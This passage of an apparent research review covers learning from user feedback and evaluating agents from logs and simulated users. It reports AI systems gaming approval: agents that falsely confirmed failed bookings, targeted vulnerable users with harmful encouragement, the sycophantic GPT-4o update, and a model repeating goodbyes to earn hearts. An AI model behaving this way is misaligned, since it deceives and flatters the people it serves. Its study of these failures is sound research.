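Praise was also a poor guide to quality, and its meaning can differ between logs. In both logs, requests that led to praise were slightly more toxic than random requests, and the researchers noticed that users often praised a model for answering something it should have refused. In LMSYS, the requests that led to praise were of lower quality on average than random ones, and many were attempts to get around the model's safety training. In WildChat, the requests that led to praise were of the highest quality.

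#### Does the content of a complaint help?

The researchers next tested whether a model learns more from the content of a complaint than from the fact that someone complained. GPT-4o-mini wrote new replies to 20,000 requests where users had apparently complained. In one version it saw only the request, while in the other it also saw the original reply and the complaint. The researchers then trained two older 7-billion-parameter models, Vicuna and Mistral, to imitate the new replies.

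The table shows the results for WildChat. KTO trains a model on replies labelled good or bad, without needing paired replies. MT-Bench has 80 short questions written by people, while WildBench has longer and more complex requests from real users. The two benchmarks use different scales.

| Training | MT-Bench, Vicuna | MT-Bench, Mistral | WildBench, Vicuna | WildBench, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
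| None | 6.09 | 3.09 | 26.0 | −19.0 |
| KTO on logged replies, using praise and complaints | 6.15 | 5.08 | 24.3 | 11.7 |
| New replies to random requests | 6.19 | 5.96 | 28.7 | 56.2 |
| New replies where users complained | 6.38 | 5.77 | 28.0 | 51.7 |
| The same, written with the complaint | 6.86 | 6.32 | 23.4 | 31.8 |

Using the user's complaint gave the best scores on the short MT-Bench questions but lowered both scores on the longer WildBench requests. With LMSYS data, it improved Vicuna's MT-Bench score, made no difference to Mistral's, and again lowered both WildBench scores. Mistral's large gains came mostly from imitating a stronger model, since that model's new replies to random requests helped Mistral almost as much or more.

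Liu and colleagues offer two possible explanations but tested neither. Targeted corrections may help only with easier tasks. Alternatively, users may already state exactly what they want in WildBench requests, so a model that has learned to guess unstated wishes would follow those requests less closely.

The second explanation fits how the researchers built the training data. Suppose a customer asks for the full refund policy and then asks for it in one sentence. The training example pairs the original request with the one-sentence answer, so the model learns to give one sentence to people who ask for the full policy. A scoring model's judgements of the LMSYS replies support this explanation. Given only the original request, the scoring model rated the reply written with the complaint higher 19% of the time. Given the complaint as well, it did so 48% of the time, still no better than a tie.

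### Better results from follow-up messages

Kleine Buening and colleagues had more success with the same source of conversations. Their method doesn't write new replies or classify feedback. Instead, it compares how likely the model finds each token of the logged reply with and without knowledge of the user's next message, $o$:

$$A_i = \log \pi(a_i \mid h, o, a_{<i}) - \log \pi(a_i \mid h, a_{<i})$$

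Here $a_i$ is a token in the reply and $a_{<i}$ is everything before it in that reply. Suppose the agent drafts an email that begins with "Hey", and the user then asks for a formal tone. If adding this message to the model's context lowers the probability of "Hey" from 0.20 to 0.02, then $A_i = \log 0.1 \approx -2.3$, and training makes "Hey" less likely after similar requests for an email. In the researchers' examples, unrelated follow-ups gave values close to zero, so they would have little effect on training.

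The researchers trained on 14,000 WildFeedback conversations, which contain about 50,000 replies with a follow-up. WildFeedback keeps only about 3% of WildChat, chosen for signs of feedback, so they also trained one model on a random WildChat sample of the same size. The table shows benchmark scores.

| Model and training | General chat | Exact instructions | Hard maths and coding | Creative writing | Knowledge |
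|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, none | 49.3 | 83.9 | 14.0 | 13.7 | 62.5 |
| Qwen3-8B, WildFeedback | 51.9 | 85.0 | 15.5 | 16.2 | 63.3 |
| Qwen3-8B, random WildChat | 50.7 | 84.5 | 13.4 | 14.0 | 62.4 |
| Qwen3-4B, none | 37.9 | 81.9 | 9.0 | 8.0 | 58.1 |
| Qwen3-4B, WildFeedback | 46.1 | 83.2 | 7.8 | 7.9 | 58.0 |

Two 7-billion-parameter Olmo3 models also improved, by at most 1.8 points on any test. Training Qwen3-4B to imitate the logged replies cut its general chat score from 37.9 to 18.9, so the gains don't come from imitation. Follow-up messages can therefore improve a model even when the replies they refer to are worse than its own.

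Most of the gains are small, though, and the score for hard maths and coding fell in two of the three Qwen3 experiments. Liu and colleagues also found losses on harder requests. The two studies differ in base models, filtering, training method and benchmarks, so their results don't show which of these matters most. Both used automated scoring, so neither shows whether the people who complained would prefer the new model.

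The method also depends on the model interpreting the follow-up correctly. Wang, Su and colleagues point out that feedback that differs greatly from a model's predictions could be valuable new knowledge or noise, and the model can't separate the two. Kleine Buening and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't distinguish well-meant feedback from attempts to steer a model towards unsafe behaviour.

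### When repeated learning from reactions fails

Kongsilp (2026), in *Learning through Discernment*, studied agents based on small Qwen3 models. The agents attempted 30 tasks a day and trained each night on the attempts that a judge had accepted. The study covers 127 runs, the longest lasting a year.

Most runs used a 0.6-billion-parameter model on WebShop, with a simulated user who knew whether each purchase was right. This user reacted plainly in the early experiments, but later behaved more like a real person and might thank the agent after a failure or move on without comment. In some runs, the judge was a separate small model, called the reader, which was given the user's reaction but not the result. The table shows average scores out of 100 after 14 days. The starting score was about 13.

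| How the judge chose attempts | Simulated user | Score on day 14 |
|---|---|---|
| True outcome | Plain | 63.2 |
| User's stated verdict, read without error | Plain | 41.6 |
| Model's judgement of its own work | Plain | 27.0 |
| The same, with the user's words | Plain | 23.1 |
| No training | Plain | 14.2 |
| Second version of the reader | Lifelike | 22.5 |
| Third version of the reader | Lifelike | 45.1 |

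The models that judged their own work reached 55 after a week, then lost most of the gain. With the second version of the reader, three of the five runs fell to almost zero after the first night because the models stopped buying anything. Each had trained on one to three failed attempts in which the user warmly thanked the agent before giving up. The successful models' improvement on WebShop came almost entirely from learning to complete a purchase rather than to choose better products, so a few bad examples could undo it.

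The third version first checked whether a message was a clear verdict on the result. It mistook 1.0% of polite complaints and give-ups for success, compared with 15.8% for the second version. Four of its five runs scored between 53 and 60 on day 14, and the fifth collapsed after one such mistake. By day 60 the other four had fallen to between 9 and 22, while runs that used the true outcome stayed near 62. Few of the accepted attempts were failures, but clear approval was so rare that the models had only about two new examples a day. Kongsilp doesn't know whether this shortage caused the decline.

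#### When the user can't see the result

The last experiment used τ²-bench, a customer-service benchmark where the simulated customer can't see the company's database. The reader interpreted the customers' thanks correctly, but only 20% of the conversations it accepted had succeeded. Across three runs, the share of test tasks that a 1.7-billion-parameter model completed fell from 23% to 4% on average.

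Performance also fell, to 13%, in runs that trained only on true successes, so mistaken thanks don't fully explain the drop. About three quarters of those successes came from airline tasks, and performance on other tasks got worse. The experiment also had no run without training for comparison.

Kongsilp advises developers to trust a user's verdict only when the user could check the result, to ignore unclear reactions, and to add verified outcomes where they exist. Under this advice, the kettle shop would ask customers whether an explanation was clear, but check payment records to find out whether a refund arrived.

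All the users in this study were simulated. Kongsilp designed the WebShop user and built the third reader after seeing how the second had misread that user. Across 97 runs, a higher share of failures among the training examples was associated with a lower final score, but this is partly circular, since a collapsed model produces only failures. The evidence from the first night is less circular. Of the 20 runs that used a reader, seven trained on a failure that night, and six of those seven ended with scores of 3 or less.

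### Training on simulated approval

An agent can learn to deceive users who can't check what it does. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, repeatedly trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on conversations with simulated thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings. In one task, the agent tried to book a ticket, but the booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users tended to give bad ratings when told about the error. The agent learned to say that the booking had succeeded, or to talk the user out of the trip.

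In simulated therapy conversations, the agent learned to encourage drug use, theft or violence when users wanted support for it. This happened even when only 2% of users rewarded such replies. The agent used background information to identify those users and behaved properly with the rest.

The researchers then had GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations from the training data. In the booking task, this stopped the false confirmations, but the agent more often discouraged users from booking, which is harder to detect. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed no change after training on approval, and showed none when only 2% of users were vulnerable.

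Williams and colleagues simulated all the user feedback, and they acknowledge that it doesn't represent real users in every setting. Their study shows that training can produce models that exploit vulnerable users if such users exist, but it doesn't measure how common they are.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model that people used through ChatGPT, and the new version was clearly more sycophantic than the old one. It flattered users, agreed with their doubts, stoked their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes involving memory and fresher data.

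OpenAI's tests on fixed datasets had generally looked good. In an A/B test, which compares versions of a model on separate groups of users, the few users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI's launch checks included no specific test for sycophancy. OpenAI gave more weight to the positive user data and released the update. By Sunday 27 April the problem was clear. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about a day.

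OpenAI is less certain about the cause. It believes the combined changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user ratings probably made the problem worse. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter account from earlier that week, more firmly attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. Neither account compares the update with a version trained without the ratings, so the size of the ratings' effect is unknown. Sycophancy may also have other sources. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) cites evidence of it in models that had received no feedback training, although a later test on OpenAI's models didn't reproduce that result.

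OpenAI first went back to the earlier model. It then said it was adding sycophancy tests to its launch checks. It promised to let behaviour problems block a launch even when A/B results look good, to take testers' impressions more seriously and to give long-term satisfaction more weight.

### Later evidence from real users

Han and colleagues ran a comparison that OpenAI's accounts lack, training three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model that differed only in how strongly training rewarded replies likely to receive a heart. A separate model predicted those hearts from past conversations. Across ten earlier chatbots, its average score correlated at 0.95 with the actual change in hearts. They then randomly assigned users to the three versions, each of which answered at least a million prompts. They measured helpfulness with a preference model fitted to expert judgements.

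| Weight on predicted hearts | Change in hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Users gave more hearts, but the highest weight also made the model say goodbye when users did not want to leave, and in some conversations it did so at every turn. In the training log, messages containing "bye" had been twice as likely as average to receive a heart. This is another example of over-optimisation, where the learned score is a prediction of hearts. The model that predicted hearts also gave low scores to some justified refusals and was poor at telling factual replies from non-factual ones.

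The harm was much milder than in the simulations by Williams and colleagues. Han and colleagues also rewarded helpfulness and safety, and penalised the model for moving too far from its starting point.

Users can also favour responses with more serious problems. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for conversations with Anthropic's Claude that could distort a user's beliefs or values, or lead the user to act against those values. Severe cases of each kind made up fewer than one in a thousand of 1.5 million conversations. Claude confirmed some users' beliefs that they were being persecuted, and wrote every message that some others sent to a romantic partner. In a separate set of conversations with user feedback, users gave moderate and severe cases a thumbs up more often than average.

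Sharma and colleagues note that some people may want to hand over such decisions. But they found users who had sent messages written by Claude and later regretted it, saying things such as "it wasn't me". A thumbs up given before the user sent the message could not reflect that regret.

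## Can a new agent be judged from old logs alone?

A developer wants to know how well a new agent will perform before customers use it. Off-policy evaluation estimates this from data that another policy produced. Even if the logged rewards are perfectly accurate, the log contains outcomes only for the replies that were sent. To make the estimate, the developer can reweight the logged interactions, learn a value function for the new agent, or build a model that generates the missing interactions.

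### Importance weighting

Importance weighting counts a logged interaction more heavily if the new policy is more likely to produce it. The weight is the new policy's probability of the whole interaction divided by the behaviour policy's. Customers respond in the same way to the same history and reply whoever wrote it, so their probabilities cancel and only the agent's choices remain:

$$w_i = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \frac{\pi(a_t \mid h_t)}{\pi_\beta(a_t \mid h_t)} \qquad \hat J = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\, G_i$$

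Here $G_i$ is the return of logged interaction $i$, and $n$ is the number of interactions.

In the earlier example, staff offered a refund 75% of the time and store credit 25% of the time, with success rates of 80% and 40%. Suppose a new agent would offer the refund 95% of the time. Each refund conversation has a weight of $0.95/0.75 \approx 1.27$, and each store-credit conversation $0.05/0.25 = 0.2$. The estimate is $0.75 \times 1.27 \times 0.8 + 0.25 \times 0.2 \times 0.4 \approx 0.78$, which is the new agent's expected success rate. The method needs no value estimates, but the behaviour policy must have sometimes taken each action the new agent might take. If staff never offered a half refund, reweighting the logs can't show how often that offer would succeed.

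#### When one record decides the estimate

With text, each token's probability ratio multiplies the weight. If each of 200 logged tokens is 10% likelier under the new policy, the weight is $1.1^{200} \approx 190$ million. In a log of 10,000 conversations, a single success with this weight adds 19,000 to the estimate, although the return of a conversation is at most 1. Weighted importance sampling divides by the sum of the weights instead of by $n$, which keeps the estimate between the lowest and highest logged returns, but in this example the estimate would be the return of that one conversation.

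The weights average 1 over everything the behaviour policy might write, so at most one record in 190 million can have a weight this large. A typical log contains none, and most of its weights may be close to zero. The plain estimate is then usually too low and occasionally enormous.

Effective sample size measures how many equally weighted records would be about as informative as the weighted log:

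$$\text{ESS} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

The effective sample size is 10,000 if all 10,000 weights are equal, but barely above 1 if one weight is 190 million and the others are 1. In less extreme cases, increases and decreases in token probability partly cancel. Suppose each logged token is equally likely to be 10% more or 10% less probable under the new policy. The expected effective sample size is then divided by about 1.01 for each token. It falls to about 14% of the log's size after 200 tokens, and after 2,000 tokens it has been divided by roughly 440 million.

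Real agents can differ this much from the models that produced their logs. Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2026) compared the two in *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* and found weights spanning 16 to 30 orders of magnitude.

#### What the log must record

To compute the weights, a developer needs the probability of each action at the moment the agent chose it. That probability depends on the model version, the instructions, the full history and the sampling settings, so it is safest to save it with the action. Logs of actions taken by human staff don't include these probabilities.

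Landesberg and Narayan (2025) found in *Causal Judge Evaluation* that recomputing them later is unreliable. Their log consisted of 4,961 requests from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare models, and replies by Llama 3.3 70B. One "new" policy used the same model and instructions with a different random seed, so all its weights should have been 1, but the effective sample size was only 26% of the log.

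The researchers then smoothed the weights to make them less extreme. The last column of the table shows how many logged replies were typical of the new policy, by a standard that 90% of its own replies meet.

| New policy | ESS, raw weights | ESS, smoothed weights | Logged replies typical of the new policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same model and instructions | 26.2% | 99.0% | 79.6% |
| Same model, changed instructions | 0.6% | 95.4% | 49.4% |
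| Larger Llama model | 0.7% | 82.1% | 19.0% |
| Deliberately unhelpful model | 0.4% | 84.6% | 25.6% |

Smoothing raised the effective sample size, but the estimates still ranked only 47% of policy pairs correctly, about the same as guessing. A high effective sample size means only that the weights are nearly equal. If they were exactly equal, every policy's estimate would be the log's average. Landesberg and Narayan recommend relying on logged data only when at least 70% of logged replies are typical of the new policy.

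The log must also contain the action that took effect. Liu and colleagues describe an agent that wrote "go to garbagecan 1" in a simulated household. The software found no matching command and executed "go to cabinet 1" instead. A log containing only the agent's text would pair the model's token probabilities for that text with the outcome of a different command.

Weighting becomes more practical when the agent chooses among a few broad actions. *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users* (2025) weights a coaching agent's choice of tool and style at each turn, not its wording. The logging probabilities are estimates, and the evaluation caps every weight at 50, which affected at most 0.29% of them. The paper does not claim to measure long-term value without bias. *Discovering High-Quality Chess Puzzles with Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) used logging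 probabilities that were known, but still found weights over 256-step sequences impractical. It weights each step separately and keeps every weight between 0.1 and 10. The resulting estimate is less noisy but biased, because it ignores how the new policy's earlier choices would have changed later situations.

### Fitted Q evaluation

Fitted Q evaluation learns the new policy's value by bootstrapping. For each logged step, it trains a network towards the target

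$$y = r + \gamma \sum_{a'} \pi(a' \mid h')\, Q_{\bar\theta}(h',a')$$

and then averages $\sum_a \pi(a \mid h_1)\,Q_\theta(h_1,a)$ over the logged opening histories $h_1$. Q-learning would use the highest value in the target, whereas this method uses the average under the policy it is evaluating. It needs no logging probabilities and multiplies no weights.

As with Double Q-learning, a second network trained on the same log may overrate the same unlogged replies as the first. Summing over all possible replies is also impractical for free text.

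Doubly robust methods combine both approaches by using weighted logged outcomes to correct the network's estimates. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) explains that researchers developed them because importance weighting alone was too noisy. But they still use the weights, and in the experiments by Liu and colleagues, one doubly robust estimate reached about $6 \times 10^{20}$ on a task whose true scores lie between 0 and 1.

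### A tutoring agent that looked 58% better than people

A Stanford student course project, Bora's *Learning Adaptive Tutor Policies for Conversational Language Learning via Offline Reinforcement Learning*, shows how hard it can be to interpret a good result. The project used 503 logged episodes from a language-tutoring product, with 10,222 tutor turns. At each turn the agent picks one of eight teaching moves, such as asking a follow-up question or giving an example, and a language model writes the words.

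The reward depends on the student's next message. Any reply earns 1, plus 0.5 each for reaching 5, 15 and 30 words. Very short replies, silence and ending early reduce the reward. The logged tutors' return of 26.55 comes directly from the data, while the other values are fitted Q estimates from five training runs.

| Policy | Estimated value |
|---|---|
| Random moves | 9.94 ± 1.12 |
| Imitation | 24.30 ± 0.98 |
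| Implicit Q-learning | 24.72 ± 1.36 |
| Always asking a follow-up question | 26.17 ± 0.69 |
| Logged tutors | 26.55 |
| Conservative Q-learning | 41.97 ± 3.62 |

Bora concludes that the figure for conservative Q-learning, which lowers the estimated values of actions missing from the logs during training, is an artefact of the evaluation. No student talked to these agents, so their true values are unknown and the conclusion rests on three arguments.

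The agent switched only about 11% of its choices from one type of move to another, mainly from follow-up questions to examples, and Bora argues that so small a change can't raise the true value by 58%. This argument is suggestive but not conclusive, because two agents can use each type of move as often as each other and still choose different moves in every situation, and a few well-timed choices can keep a student from leaving.

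Bora varied how consistently the agent chose its highest-rated move, and the agent's estimated value rose from 22.34 to 42.34 as its choices became more consistent. This rise could reflect a genuine gain or an unreliable estimate. Bora writes that a genuine gain would not depend on this setting, but if the ratings were correct, following them more closely would also raise the true value.

The remaining argument compares the agent with a policy that always asks a follow-up question. That policy is also completely consistent but scores close to the logged tutors, so consistency alone doesn't inflate the estimate. Follow-up questions make up 73% of the log, and Bora infers that the inflation comes from less common moves. The comparison is useful, but it doesn't show that the higher estimate is wrong, since a better policy should also beat a fixed rule. Examples weren't especially rare, with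 1,445 in the log, so any shortage of data must concern examples in particular situations.

The reward rules provide stronger evidence. Episodes averaged about 20 tutor turns and a turn can earn at most 2.5, so with $\gamma = 0.99$ the average return can't exceed about 46 at the logged lengths. To reach 41.97, more than half of the students' replies would need at least 30 words, even if all the others had 15. In the log, replies averaged 17.6 words after follow-up questions and only 8.9 after examples, which the agent used more often. Tutors may have given examples mainly to struggling students, so the 8.9 average could understate the effect of examples.

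Bora also tried a simpler reward of at most 1 per turn. The logged episodes could then average no more than 18.5, but the estimate for conservative Q-learning was 19.90. Longer conversations could explain both results, but under the simpler reward they would have to average more than 22 turns, with a reply to every turn. Under the original reward, they would have to last about 34 turns if the reward per turn stayed at the tutors' level. Nothing in the project suggests that giving more examples would lengthen conversations in this way.

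The estimate of 41.97 is therefore very probably too high, but the agent could be somewhat better or worse than the tutors. The ordinary-looking scores are uncertain too. An agent that imitates the tutors should earn about as much as they did, so its score of 24.30 suggests an error of around two points even for familiar behaviour. The gap between imitation and implicit Q-learning, which learns from logged actions without taking a maximum, is only 0.42, smaller than that error.

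### Correcting a judge with similar replies

For single replies, a developer can avoid reweighting the logs by having the new model answer the logged requests and scoring its answers with another model. Landesberg and Narayan tested this with a cheap judge model, adjusting its scores to match a sample of GPT-5's, which stood in for human ratings. The adjusted scores ranked 94% of model pairs correctly, but they were 0.31 too high for a deliberately unhelpful model, on a scale from 0 to 1.

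Xiang, Zhang and Cai (2026), in *OTROPE*, correct the judge with human labels on an older model's replies. Let $g$ be the human label, $\hat g$ the judge's prediction, $z_i$ one of $n$ labelled old replies with its request, and $\tilde z_j$ one of $N$ new ones. The estimate is

$$\hat J = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \hat g(\tilde z_j) + \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i \left(g(z_i) - \hat g(z_i)\right)$$

The first term is the judge's average score for the new replies. The second adds the judge's typical error, giving more weight to old replies that resemble the new ones. To find the weights, the method turns each reply into an embedding, a list of numbers representing its meaning, and minimises the total distance needed to match the old replies to the new ones. In the basic version, $w_i$ is the share of new replies whose nearest old reply is $z_i$. The researchers use a smoothed version that is faster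 to compute. Neither version uses token probabilities.

They tested the method on human preferences from RewardBench 2 and Chatbot Arena, estimating how often people would prefer the new model's reply to another model's. The table shows the average error over ten runs, where 0.1 means ten percentage points. The judge was a weighted combination of small language models in every column except the last.

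| New policy | Importance weighting | Doubly robust | Unweighted correction | OTROPE | DeepSeek-V3.1 as sole judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet and human replies | 0.263 | 0.129 | 0.105 | 0.071 | 0.164 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.273 | 0.125 | 0.139 | 0.103 | 0.159 |
| GPT-4 | 0.414 | 0.088 | 0.086 | 0.049 | 0.153 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.272 | 0.065 | 0.075 | 0.010 | 0.228 |

OTROPE had the lowest error in every row, but its error for Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a standard deviation of 0.077, so its lead there is weak. An error of ten points would hide most differences between two versions of the same agent. For GPT-4, replacing the embeddings with simple word counts cut the error from 0.049 to 0.013 with this judge, but raised it from 0.029 to 0.114 when the small models decided by majority vote.

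The method assumes that the old replies cover the same range of meanings as the new ones, and that the judge makes similar errors on similar replies. The second assumption could fail when one word reverses the meaning. "Your refund is approved" and "your refund is not approved" may have similar embeddings, but a judge could be right about one and wrong about the other. The guarantee also weakens as replies vary in more ways. If they vary along ten independent dimensions, halving one part of the error bound takes about 1,000 times as many labels. Xiang and colleagues have not extended the method to conversations with several turns, where the new agent's replies would change what users write next.

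### Generating the missing interactions

Model-based evaluation covers several turns by learning how the environment responds. The developer trains a world model on the log to predict what comes back after each action, lets the new agent interact with it $M$ times, and averages the predicted returns $\hat G_1, \dots, \hat G_M$:

$$\hat J = \frac{\hat G_1 + \hat G_2 + \dots + \hat G_M}{M}$$

The world model can be wrong after actions that the log lacks, and an early error changes everything that follows.

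Liu and colleagues built a world model that produces an embedding of the next observation instead of writing it token by token. The model uses diffusion, which starts from random noise and removes it in steps. A small adapter then converts the embedding into a form the agent can read. This design is meant to keep errors from building up within one observation, though they can still build up from one turn to the next.

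The researchers tested agents for question answering, science tasks, household tasks and online shopping. They made five versions of each agent by replacing 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of its actions with random ones, then compared the estimates with real scores. A rank correlation of 1 means the estimates put the five versions in the same order as the real scores.

| Agent | Rank correlation | Real score, no random actions | Estimate | Real score, all random actions | Estimate |
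|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (questions) | 0.90 | 0.165 | 0.508 | 0.065 | 0.364 |
| ScienceWorld | 0.82 | 0.141 | 0.589 | 0.016 | 0.478 |
| ALFWorld, earlier version | 0.67 | 0.153 | 0.554 | 0.000 | 0.541 |
| ALFWorld, later version | 0.80 | 0.250 | 0.792 | 0.000 | 0.778 |
| WebShop | 0.90 | 0.073 | 0.484 | 0.032 | 0.458 |

The average correlation, including a sixth test that pooled two agents, was 0.82, compared with 0.48 for weighted importance sampling and 0.10 for fitted Q evaluation. But the ranking task was easy. Someone who had never seen the log could guess that more random actions make an agent worse. Measured against the real scores, this guess does as well as the world model on two of the five agents and better on the other three. Five versions are also very few, and the 95% interval for the earlier ALFWorld agent's correlation runs from −0.91 to 1.00.

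The estimates are far higher than real scores. An agent acting entirely at random never succeeded on ALFWorld, but its estimated scores in the two world models were 0.541 and 0.778. Random behaviour is the same whichever agent it replaces, so the difference between those estimates comes from the evaluation set-up. This means a developer can't compare two agents by testing each in its own world model.

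The theory also has a problem, because the world model steers its responses towards situations where the new agent's likely next actions fit well, whereas a real shop responds only to what the agent has already done. Liu and colleagues state that their formula reproduces the new agent's interactions exactly if the model of the log is perfect, but the formula multiplies the behaviour policy's probabilities by the new policy's instead of replacing them. For example, if staff offered refunds 75% of the time and the new agent would do so 50% of the time, the formula still gives 75%. Steering improved the rankings in some tests, but it is not guaranteed to match the real environment.

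### Questions a log can answer

Meta has compared predictions of this kind with the behaviour of real users. Li, Nath and colleagues (2026), in *From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions*, trained a classifier on logged conversations to predict whether a user would start a new session within six hours. They ran each candidate version of an assistant on the same 4,832 conversation histories, scored its replies, and later compared the scores with A/B test results. The adjusted score in the table also uses earlier A/B tests and whether the two versions being compared belong to the same capability tier.

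| Versions compared | Comparisons | Clear differences in A/B tests | Raw score: right / opposite direction | Adjusted score: right / opposite direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same capability tier | 78 | 33 | 23 / 0 | 25 / 0 |
| Different tiers | 35 | 35 | 1 / 31 | 33 / 0 |

The score trained on the log was useful for comparing similar versions, although another 17 of its predictions for them had no clear result in the A/B tests. For versions in different tiers, it almost always predicted the wrong winner. The adjustment fixed this, but it relied on live experiments, which a developer with only a log doesn't have. The 113 comparisons are not independent, because many share a version or come from the same experiment. The A/B tests also measure users' engagement over seven days, not whether the assistant helped them.

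A log is most useful for evaluating small changes and replies that it covers well, and for ranking similar agents. In the earlier example, the kettle shop could use its log to estimate the effect of offering refunds 95% of the time instead of 75%, provided that customers and rules stay the same. The effective sample size would be about 82% of the log. The shop couldn't use the log to predict how customers will respond to a half refund, or to reliably forecast the success rate of an agent that writes very differently from the staff. To learn about half refunds, the shop would have to offer some. If its current agent offered them in a random 5% of suitable conversations and recorded that probability, 1,000 such conversations would provide about 50 outcomes, which the shop could use to estimate their effect.

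## How well do simulated users and environments predict real results?

The kettle shop could try half refunds on simulated customers before offering them to real ones. A user simulator can respond to anything the new agent writes, including replies that appear in no log. It can also repeat the same request many times for little money. Simulators write the user's messages, and a mistake in those messages changes the conversation. Some simulators also grade the agent afterwards, and a mistake in grading changes only the score.

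### How τ-bench works

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) is a widely used test of customer-service agents, with 115 tasks for an online shop and 50 for an airline. The agent gets a policy document and tools for reading and changing a database. A language model plays the customer, following a written instruction that the agent can't see. In one task, the customer wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If only the return or the exchange is possible, the customer prefers whichever saves more money, but wants to know how much each would save.

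When the conversation ends, a program gives a reward of 1 or 0. The agent earns a 1 if the database is in the only correct final state and the agent's messages contain the required facts. In this example, the water bottle must be returned and the messages must include the amounts 54.04 and 41.64. Any conversation that meets both conditions earns the 1. The check misses some broken rules, such as issuing the return without asking the customer to confirm.

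The simulated customer cost about $0.23 per shopping task, which made repeated attempts affordable. If an agent succeeds in $c$ of $n$ attempts at a task, the estimated chance that $k$ attempts would all succeed is

$$\text{pass}^k = \binom{c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

An agent that succeeds in six of eight attempts has a success rate of 75%, but its pass$^4$, the estimated chance that four attempts all succeed, is $15/70 \approx 21\%$. In 2024, GPT-4o completed 61% of the shopping tasks on average, but its pass$^8$ was below 25%. Real customers with the same request may vary more than a simulator does across attempts, so an agent could be even less consistent with them.

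### Simulated customers compared with 451 people

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people play the customer in 165 tasks. The people formed three separate groups, each covering every task. Everyone talked to the same agent, GPT-5.2, and then answered questions about it. The researchers also had 31 language models play the same customers with that agent.

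Their User-Sim Index is the average of six scores from 0 to 100:

- style, such as message length and politeness
- information, meaning how much the user reveals and how early
- clarification, such as questions and expressions of doubt
- reactions to errors, such as frustration, accusations and changes of plan
- outcomes, meaning whether the agent succeeds as often as it does with people
- ratings, meaning whether the simulator judges the agent as people do

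For the first four, the researchers compare how often simulators and people show each behaviour. If the rates are $M$ and $H$, the score is $100 \times 2\min(M,H)/(M+H)$. GPT-4o was polite in 49.0% of its messages and people in 15.3%, so GPT-4o scores 48 for politeness. For outcomes, the researchers sort tasks into five levels of difficulty and average the gaps between the two success rates:

$$\text{gap} = \sum_{b=1}^{5} \frac{n_b}{N}\left|\hat p_{\text{sim}}(b) - \hat p_{\text{human}}(b)\right|$$

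Here $n_b$ is the number of the $N$ tasks that are at level $b$. The table shows this gap in percentage points (lower is better), and the index uses 100 minus the gap.

| User | Style | Information | Clarification | Reactions | Ratings | Outcome gap | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, compared with one another | 87.4 | 97.9 | 88.0 | 93.5 | 97.4 | 8.1 | 92.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45.1 | 86.6 | 74.5 | 87.6 | 74.3 | 11.9 | 76.0 |
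| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 51.6 | 88.9 | 68.2 | 76.9 | 73.7 | 11.1 | 74.7 |
| GPT-5.1 | 47.3 | 77.4 | 73.3 | 88.1 | 72.1 | 17.2 | 73.5 |
| GPT-4o | 31.5 | 84.4 | 74.6 | 72.4 | 73.7 | 9.6 | 71.2 |
| UserLM-8B | 30.8 | 50.8 | 56.8 | 80.0 | 67.4 | 14.0 | 62.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 26.4 | 71.2 | 50.8 | 48.9 | 72.7 | 8.1 | 60.3 |
| HumanLM-opinion | 30.1 | 19.5 | 38.5 | 50.7 | 61.6 | 19.2 | 46.9 |

DeepSeek-V3.1 had the highest index of all 31 simulators, but it was still almost 17 points below the human figure. A high index also doesn't reliably mean that a simulator predicts an agent's success well. Claude 3.7 Sonnet has one of the lowest indices, but its outcome gap is as small as the gap between groups of people. GPT-5.1 has a much higher index and twice the outcome gap. A developer who only wants to know how often an agent will succeed should use the outcome gap rather than the index.

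#### An easier customer

Most simulators were more cooperative than people. Only 1% of GPT-4o's messages had three words or fewer, compared with 29% of people's. Simulators also tended to give details early and to suggest another approach after an error, whereas people might complain or repeat themselves. In one task, the customer had to return an air purifier. When asked for a name and postcode, the person typed only those and later couldn't identify the order, and the conversation took eight turns. GPT-4o answered in full sentences, mentioned immediately that it didn't remember the order number, and finished in three turns.

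GPT-5.2 succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people. It succeeded more often with most of the general-purpose simulators, up to 77.8% of the time. It did worse than with people when paired with any of the four models that developers had trained specifically to imitate users or sound human, including UserLM-8B and HumanLM-opinion. Zhou, Sun and colleagues think these models were bad at following the task instructions, which would lower the agent's success rate because it can't complete a task that the simulated customer doesn't request. The models' low scores for information support this view.

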